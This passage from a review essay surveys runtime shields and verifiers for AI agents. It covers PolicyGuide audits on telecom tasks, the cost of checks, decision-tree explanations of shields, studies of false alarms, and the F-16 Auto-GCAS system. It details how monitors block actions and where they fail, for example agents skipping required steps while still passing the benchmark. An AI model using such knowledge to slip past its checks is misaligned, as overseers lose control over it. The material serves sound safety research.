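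They also prove more generally that even a perfect verifier can guarantee a correct procedure only if it acts before every possible first departure from that procedure. If an agent skips a diagnosis and a shield blocks a later call, the shield may prevent some harm, but the agent has still skipped the diagnosis.

PolicyGuide needed both the graph and the separate verifier to do well. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the unguarded agent succeeded in all four attempts on 25.0% of them. That share rose to 32.5% when the agent had the graph in its instructions, to 35.0% with a verifier that had the written policy but no graph, and to 67.5% with PolicyGuide.

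#### An audit of the guided runs

An agent can reach a correct result through a faulty procedure. τ²-bench mainly checks the final state of the customer's records and what the agent told the customer, so Kang and colleagues also audited the traces of the 40 telecom tasks afterward. Two of the researchers independently wrote a checklist of required steps and their order, then agreed on a final version.

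Among PolicyGuide's successful runs, 63.4% met every requirement on the checklist, compared with 35.4% for the unguarded agent and 23.9% for PolicyGuard. So even with the best live check, the audit found skipped or misplaced steps in more than a third of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes.

#### Other ways to offer an alternative

Agent-C, another system in the review by Dantas and colleagues, acts while the model is still writing a call. Like XPOMCP, it uses an SMT solver, here to rule out text that would break a rule, so the model writes a permitted call instead. In tests with GPT-5, the share of runs that complied with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

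*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) checks the model's reasoning as well as its calls. When a check fails, the system returns to the point where the check began, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue. If the model still fails after five corrections, the system gives no answer. This feedback raised the success rate of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, from 32% to 87% on telecom tasks. That figure isn't comparable with PolicyGuide's, because the agent worked in the benchmark's "solo" mode, which has no simulated customer.

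### How long a check takes

A live check keeps the user waiting, while an offline audit can run overnight. Dantas and colleagues looked for reported delays in six systems that check agents and found a figure only for AgentSpec, which applies rules written in a small programming language and takes milliseconds per rule. None of the 38 studies in the review reports how much longer a whole task takes with a check in place.

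Wu and Gong report similar figures. Sentinel takes less than a millisecond per call, while the language model takes about 1 to 10 seconds to respond. Delay is therefore hardly a reason to prefer an audit when the checks are ordinary code.

Live checks can slow an agent considerably when the checker is itself a language model. PolicyGuide ran 7 to 11 checks per task, and the verifier generated more than 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in each one. The average retail task took 193.6 seconds, compared with 34.6 seconds for the unguarded agent, and tasks in the other two domains also took more than five times as long. The extra time works out to roughly 20 seconds per check, although some of it may come from longer conversations. The checks also cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task.

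Bhat and colleagues reduce the wait by running their checks while the model continues to write. A check that finds nothing wrong adds no delay, unless the model makes a call that would change something, such as a customer's booking. That call has to wait for the check's result.

Someone also has to write the rules. *Soteria* (2026), which describes another live check, reports that this took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, mostly spent reading the policy and checking rules that a program had generated. That checking is hard to skip. In a test cited by Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, and its translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. This is another reason to try a new rule in an offline audit before using it to block actions at run time.

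## Explaining interventions, and how people respond to them

A shield can come with a proof and still not show people why it blocked a particular action. Engineers who derive a shield from a model usually store it as a table of the actions permitted in each state. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed such a table, with 232,216 entries, for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. An operator could look up whether the car may change lanes in a given state, but the table doesn't include the reasons.

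XPOMCP avoids this problem by starting from a rule that people can read, but its guarantee is weaker. Rieder and colleagues instead keep the exact shield and add an explanation to it.

### Three trees for one blocked action

Their explanations use *decision trees*, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions such as "is the nearest object less than 5 metres away?" Researchers often use these trees to describe policies, which pick one action in each state. Shields are harder to describe because they permit a set of actions in each state. The highway car has five actions (change lanes left, change lanes right, accelerate, brake or do nothing), which can form 32 sets, so a single tree that assigns the exact set to every state can become very large.

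Rieder and colleagues therefore split the explanation into three smaller trees. The first sorts states into four categories by comparing each action's risk with a limit. As in other probabilistic shields, an action's risk is calculated by assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

| Category | Risk of the available actions | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | all within the limit | every action |
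| Critical | some within the limit, some above it | the actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | all above the limit, but no harm yet | only the safest action |
| Unsafe | the safety rule is already broken | nothing |

Suppose a vehicle at position 3 is heading toward an object at position 7, and an operator asks why the vehicle is not allowed to keep its current speed.

1. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance, 4 metres, is between 3 and 10 metres.
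2. The second tree covers only the states in that branch of the first. At less than 5 metres, braking is the only permitted action. At more than 5 metres, the vehicle could also keep its speed.
3. The third is an *execution tree*, which shows what the blocked action would lead to. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be at position 5 after one step. Even if it then brakes, it will hit the object within two more steps.

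The execution tree addresses the operator's most likely objection, that the vehicle could always brake later. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the tree lists the most probable harmful sequences of events until their combined probability exceeds the risk limit. In one test, an agent crossed a slippery grid with holes under a limit of 7.5%. The tree for one blocked move north contained sequences with a total probability of 8%, which is enough to justify the block, although the full risk may be higher.

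The first tree classifies every state correctly, so its simplicity does not come from ignoring exceptions. The shield is unchanged.

#### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues compared the size of each shield's table with the number of nodes (questions and answers) in the trees. They did this for four versions of the highway problem and two versions of a problem in which an aircraft has to follow the centre line of a taxiway.

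| Problem | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Nodes in the second tree, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiway | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
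| Slippery taxiway | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

The first tree is between 34 and 4,000 times smaller than the table. But a single tree is also far smaller than the table, and splitting it helps much only in the two highway problems with variable speed. Even there, the averages hide some large trees. In the two-lane version, one of the second-level trees has 81 nodes. (The paper's appendix also gives slightly different sizes for the largest problem, just under 70 nodes for the first tree and an average of 36 for the second.)

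The number of nodes is an imperfect measure of how hard a tree is to understand. A large tree is easier to use than it looks because an operator follows only one path through it. But a single node can require a lot of arithmetic. The highway trees test quantities such as the distance that would remain before the car broke the safety rule if it accelerated now. An expert has to define these quantities, and Rieder and colleagues note that adding one more would greatly shrink the largest tree. However, the reader would then have another definition to learn.

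They did not test the trees on people. They call them comprehensible because they are small, and leave a user study to future work.

Each second-level tree for the highway took up to about 3.6 seconds to compute on a laptop, which is fast enough for an audit but too slow for a driver about to crash. An engineer could compute these trees in advance, since each depends only on a branch of the first tree. Using them with POMCP would be harder, because the method needs a finite list of states that the agent can observe, whereas POMCP acts on beliefs.

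### Simpler shields may block more

Another option is to simplify the shield itself. In his doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) describes a shield as a sort of black box to the user. He suggests that a language model could explain its decisions, or that engineers could condense it into a decision tree that people can understand, though the simplified shield might interfere more than necessary. He leaves these ideas for future work and does not test them.

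The braking example shows what such a trade-off might look like. The rule "Brake whenever an object is within 10 metres" is much easier to remember than the first two trees. It is just as safe, but it makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily when the nearest object is between 5 and 10 metres away. That might hardly matter on an empty road, but in dense traffic, where something is nearly always within 10 metres, the vehicle would barely move.

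Simplifying can also make a shield too permissive. For example, some beliefs satisfy XPOMCP's one-line driving rule even though their risk is more than twice the permitted level. An engineer who has both an exact shield and a simple rule can guard against this by comparing them. If the exact shield allows no risk, its proof also covers the simple rule, as long as the rule permits only actions that the exact shield permits and always permits at least one. The engineer can then use a simulator to count how many extra actions the simple rule blocks before deciding whether to use it.

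### Can people use an explanation?

The value of a simple explanation depends on what people do with it. Studies of explanations usually give people a task they should do better if they have understood the agent.

One such task is to predict what the agent will do next. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), participants studied a short summary of an agent's policy and then predicted nine of its actions in states the summary left out. One of the agents chose treatments in a simulation of HIV. An auditor needs to make similar predictions, since a trace never contains every situation a planner may meet.

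Another task is choosing the better of two agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) asked people to do this after watching video summaries. Some participants saw a separate video of each agent, made with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks out moments where the choice of action matters most. Others saw moments at which the two agents would have acted differently. An engineer checking whether a repair has improved a planner could likewise study each version separately or look at where they differ.

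*From Actions to Words* (2025) compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with written summaries. Participants matched each summary to one of three agents: one that pursued a goal, one that looked only a short way ahead and one that acted at random. They also said which kind of summary they preferred. Recording both the matches and the preferences makes sense because people may prefer an explanation that doesn't help them recognise a faulty agent.

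*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compares two ways of summarizing how several agents divide up their work. Twenty people used both, one after the other, and answered questions about how the agents coordinated. They did better with the new method than with one that showed a separate diagram for each agent. This is direct evidence that the form of a summary affects what people understand, but the group was small and young, with an average age of about 22.5. The participants also rated the summaries, but only after learning how many questions they had answered correctly, so a high rating may partly reflect a good score.

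Finding the cause of a failure is the hardest part of an audit, and none of these tasks involves it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested this skill in an online study of people aged 19 to 73 who were not AI experts. They had to work out which features of an agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected or undesirable as it gathered ingredients and used devices to complete a recipe. The study treats accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort as separate outcomes, so the results can show whether an explanation helps people diagnose a fault or merely reassures them.

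Of these studies, *xSRL* (2024) comes closest to explaining a shield. It ran three user studies on an agent with a safety patch. In three videos, participants watched the agent succeed in normal conditions, fail when an attacker interfered with it, and succeed under attack once it had the patch. They then answered questions about what the agent would do and why, with and without the patch. None of the videos showed the patch failing, so participants who came to trust it would have had no reason to doubt it in cases where it doesn't work.

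### What false alarms do to the person in charge

People judge a safety system by its mistakes as well as its explanations. Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* is acting on the alarm when it sounds, and *reliance* is feeling free to attend to something else while it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed failures to reduce reliance.

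Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, and pressed a key when the value on a deliberately hard-to-read gauge left its permitted range. After some practice, each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge left its range in half of them.

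A quarter of the students had no help with the gauge. The others had an automated aid that announced failures aloud. One version was perfect. Another caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, and a third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
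|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Error in the joystick task before any alarm or failure | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

(The report's text gives the first two joystick figures the other way round, but this contradicts its own statement that the perfect aid may have helped.)

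Students whose aid raised false alarms took more than twice as long to respond to the gauge as students with no aid, and were less accurate. Students whose aid missed most failures did not do significantly worse on either measure than students with no aid. When their aid did sound, they trusted it completely and responded as fast as students with the perfect aid.

The joystick results are more surprising. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick error early in each trial, before anything had happened to the gauge. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. But their joystick error was more than twice that of students with the perfect aid. They evidently kept checking the gauge, so false alarms reduced their reliance on the aid as well as their compliance with it.

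Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. People notice a false alarm at once but may not notice a miss until much later, if at all, so false alarms may lower their general opinion of the aid more than misses do. The aid that gave false alarms also spoke in 72 of the 80 trials, while the one that missed failures spoke in 8, and the interruptions may have been distracting.

The study supports the claim that false alarms are worse than misses for the gauge task, but not clearly for the joystick task, where the difference between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. There were only eight students in each group, and one of them dropped out of the analysis. Overlooking a failure also had no serious consequences in the study. In a nuclear plant, an aid that missed 80% of failures would be much worse than one that annoyed operators with false alarms.

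#### Alarms, audits and shields

These results are most relevant to audits. Much like the students, an auditor reviewing flagged decisions has to put effort into checking each flag, which may be false. More than half of the alarms in the experiment were correct, compared with only about 7 of nearly 300 flags in the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 recorded tasks. When so few flags are correct, an auditor may well start to skim.

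A shield that replaces an action automatically doesn't depend on anyone's compliance. But compliance matters if a person has to approve or overrule each block, as when a banking agent asks its user to confirm a payment. Users who have confirmed dozens of harmless payments may confirm a fraudulent one without reading it. Reliance matters for any shield, because operators may stop monitoring the planner when the shield doesn't intervene.

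An intervention can be justified and still be unwelcome. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control, distinguishes unjustified alarms from *nuisance* alarms. A nuisance alarm is correct according to the system's settings but continues after the controller has dealt with the problem, because the system has not recognised the solution. A shield can similarly block a planner that has already accounted for a risk. For example, it may stop a robot from driving on with a low battery when the robot was about to stop at a charger that is missing from the shield's model.

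### A shield in the cockpit

The best-documented case of people using such a system comes from military aviation. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, rolls it until the wings are level, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It is a post-posed shield, except that the policy it overrides is a human pilot.

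The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) deals with accidents in which the aircraft is working properly, but the pilot may have become disoriented or fainted from the forces in a tight turn. Weber (2024), in the Air Force Research Laboratory news story *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, so they could not help an unconscious pilot.

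Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots about why they did or didn't trust Auto-GCAS. Its designers had followed three principles in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collisions came last, whereas most of the shields discussed so far put safety first and interfere only as much as safety requires.

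The designers' order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but annoys pilots so much that they leave it off half the time. A gentler version prevents 90%, and pilots always leave it on. The first would prevent about 49% of crashes overall and the second 90%.

#### The nuisance budget

The designers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards the ground in various conditions and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

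This gave the designers a period in which to intervene, which Lyons and colleagues call the *nuisance budget*. It starts when a pilot would no longer regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance and ends when even the hardest pull-up would fail to clear the ground. If it lasted two seconds in a particular dive, Auto-GCAS could intervene at any point in those two seconds without annoying the pilot or hitting the ground. Earlier systems had used height above the ground, rather than time, to decide what counted as a nuisance.

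Proofs that shields interfere minimally serve a similar purpose to the nuisance budget, but they depend only on a model of the environment. The nuisance budget also depends on which interventions the person being overruled considers too early, and a model of the environment can't provide that information.

The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoids false alarms. They also valued having seen it work reliably in tests and the fact that it pulls up the way they had been trained to.

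The cockpit display also provides a simple explanation. Two arrows move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point where Auto-GCAS will take over, and they meet when it does. The pilots said this helped them anticipate the system. The arrows contain far less information than an execution tree, but a pilot can take them in at a glance, and they appear before the intervention instead of after it.

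#### Aircraft saved and unwanted activations

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count is dated, so there may have been more saves since.

Calling an intervention a save means judging what would have happened without it. That is easy in the case Lockheed Martin describes, where a student pilot fainted during a fast manoeuvre and his F-16 was heading for the ground. When the pilot is conscious, it is harder to rule out that he would have pulled up in time.

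The Air Force Research Laboratory also claims that Auto-GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal accidents of this kind. That figure is less certain than the number of saves. Lyons and colleagues describe it as a design goal based on past accidents, and it assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had the system.

There appears to be no official figure for how often Auto-GCAS takes over when it shouldn't. Air Combat Command reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure, but this measures whether it works when it should. The aviation site Fighter Sweep quotes a test squadron pilot who recalled three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying. This is only one person's account, and even if the count is exact, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 per 1,000 hours.

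#### Who has the last word

Pilots insisted on being able to override an early version of the system, and its testers at first let them do so at any time. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog of the test team as saying that overriding the system in the wrong direction for just 0.3 seconds during a hard pull-up could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team concluded that giving pilots complete authority would make the system less protective.

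The version in service still lets the pilot override it. The same conflict arises with any shield that has a human operator, because the operator may have information the shield lacks, or may be disoriented.

#### How far the comparison goes

The interviews are good evidence about what matters to test pilots, but the sample is small, the results are qualitative, and one of the researchers, Skoog, helped to test the system. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) found that the system's engineers and test pilots had thought alike, and concluded that the design and testing encouraged pilots to trust it to the right degree. That study relied on the engineers' own perspective.

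Test pilots may also differ from pilots who receive the system with their aircraft. Lyons told Air University, the US Air Force's educational arm, that pilots did not really like the system at first. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) describe the first year of a field study in which they interviewed F-16 pilots about topics including the system's effect on their behaviour.

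Applying any of this to a planning algorithm is an argument by analogy. A pilot might resent a needless block, switch the shield off or, as Lyons and colleagues warn, become bolder because they know it is there. POMCP can't do any of these things. A policy that learns behind a shield may come to depend on it in a similar way, but because of its training rather than confidence.

The comparison with pilots fits the people around the planner better than the planner itself. A warehouse manager can switch off a shield that keeps stopping the robots, just as a pilot can switch off Auto-GCAS. But the manager is not inside the robot, so has less to lose if it crashes, and may never notice most of the interventions. Researchers could reasonably measure how many needless stops warehouse staff will accept, as the Air Force did with its pilots, but there is no reason to expect the same result.

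### More trust and better-placed trust

Increasing trust, as many studies and designers aim to do, is right only if people trust the system too little. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* warns of the opposite problem, *automation bias*, which is people's tendency to rely on AI systems too much. Trust is well placed when people accept a system's correct decisions and question its wrong ones.

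In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid raised false alarms agreed with 93% of its correct alarms and 35% of its false ones. At those rates, they made the right decision after about 81% of alarms, whereas someone who trusted the aid completely would have been right after 56%. The students' distrust improved their decisions, but it took time and attention that they needed for the other task.

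Greater trust in Auto-GCAS could even undo some of its benefit. Lyons and colleagues point out that a pilot who believes the system will always save him might fly more aggressively. The arrows on the display help careful pilots anticipate the system, but a reckless pilot could use them to fly as low as possible before it takes over. The interviews can't show how often either happens, because they recorded what pilots said about their trust, not how they flew.

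An explanation of a shield could mislead people in a different way. All three of Rieder and colleagues' trees come from the same model as the shield, so if the model is wrong, the trees will give a clear and consistent justification for a bad decision. For example, if a faulty sensor reported an object 4 metres ahead on an empty road, the trees would give a convincing explanation of why the vehicle has to brake.

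But the explanation would also state that there is an object 4 metres ahead. An operator who can see the road would know at once that this is false, but a table that only permits braking would not reveal the error. An experiment could test whether people notice such errors or accept the explanation because it sounds reasonable. It would have to include some mistaken interventions and count separately how often people accept the correct and mistaken ones, with and without the explanation. If the explanation raised both rates equally, it would have made people more trusting but no better at judging the shield.
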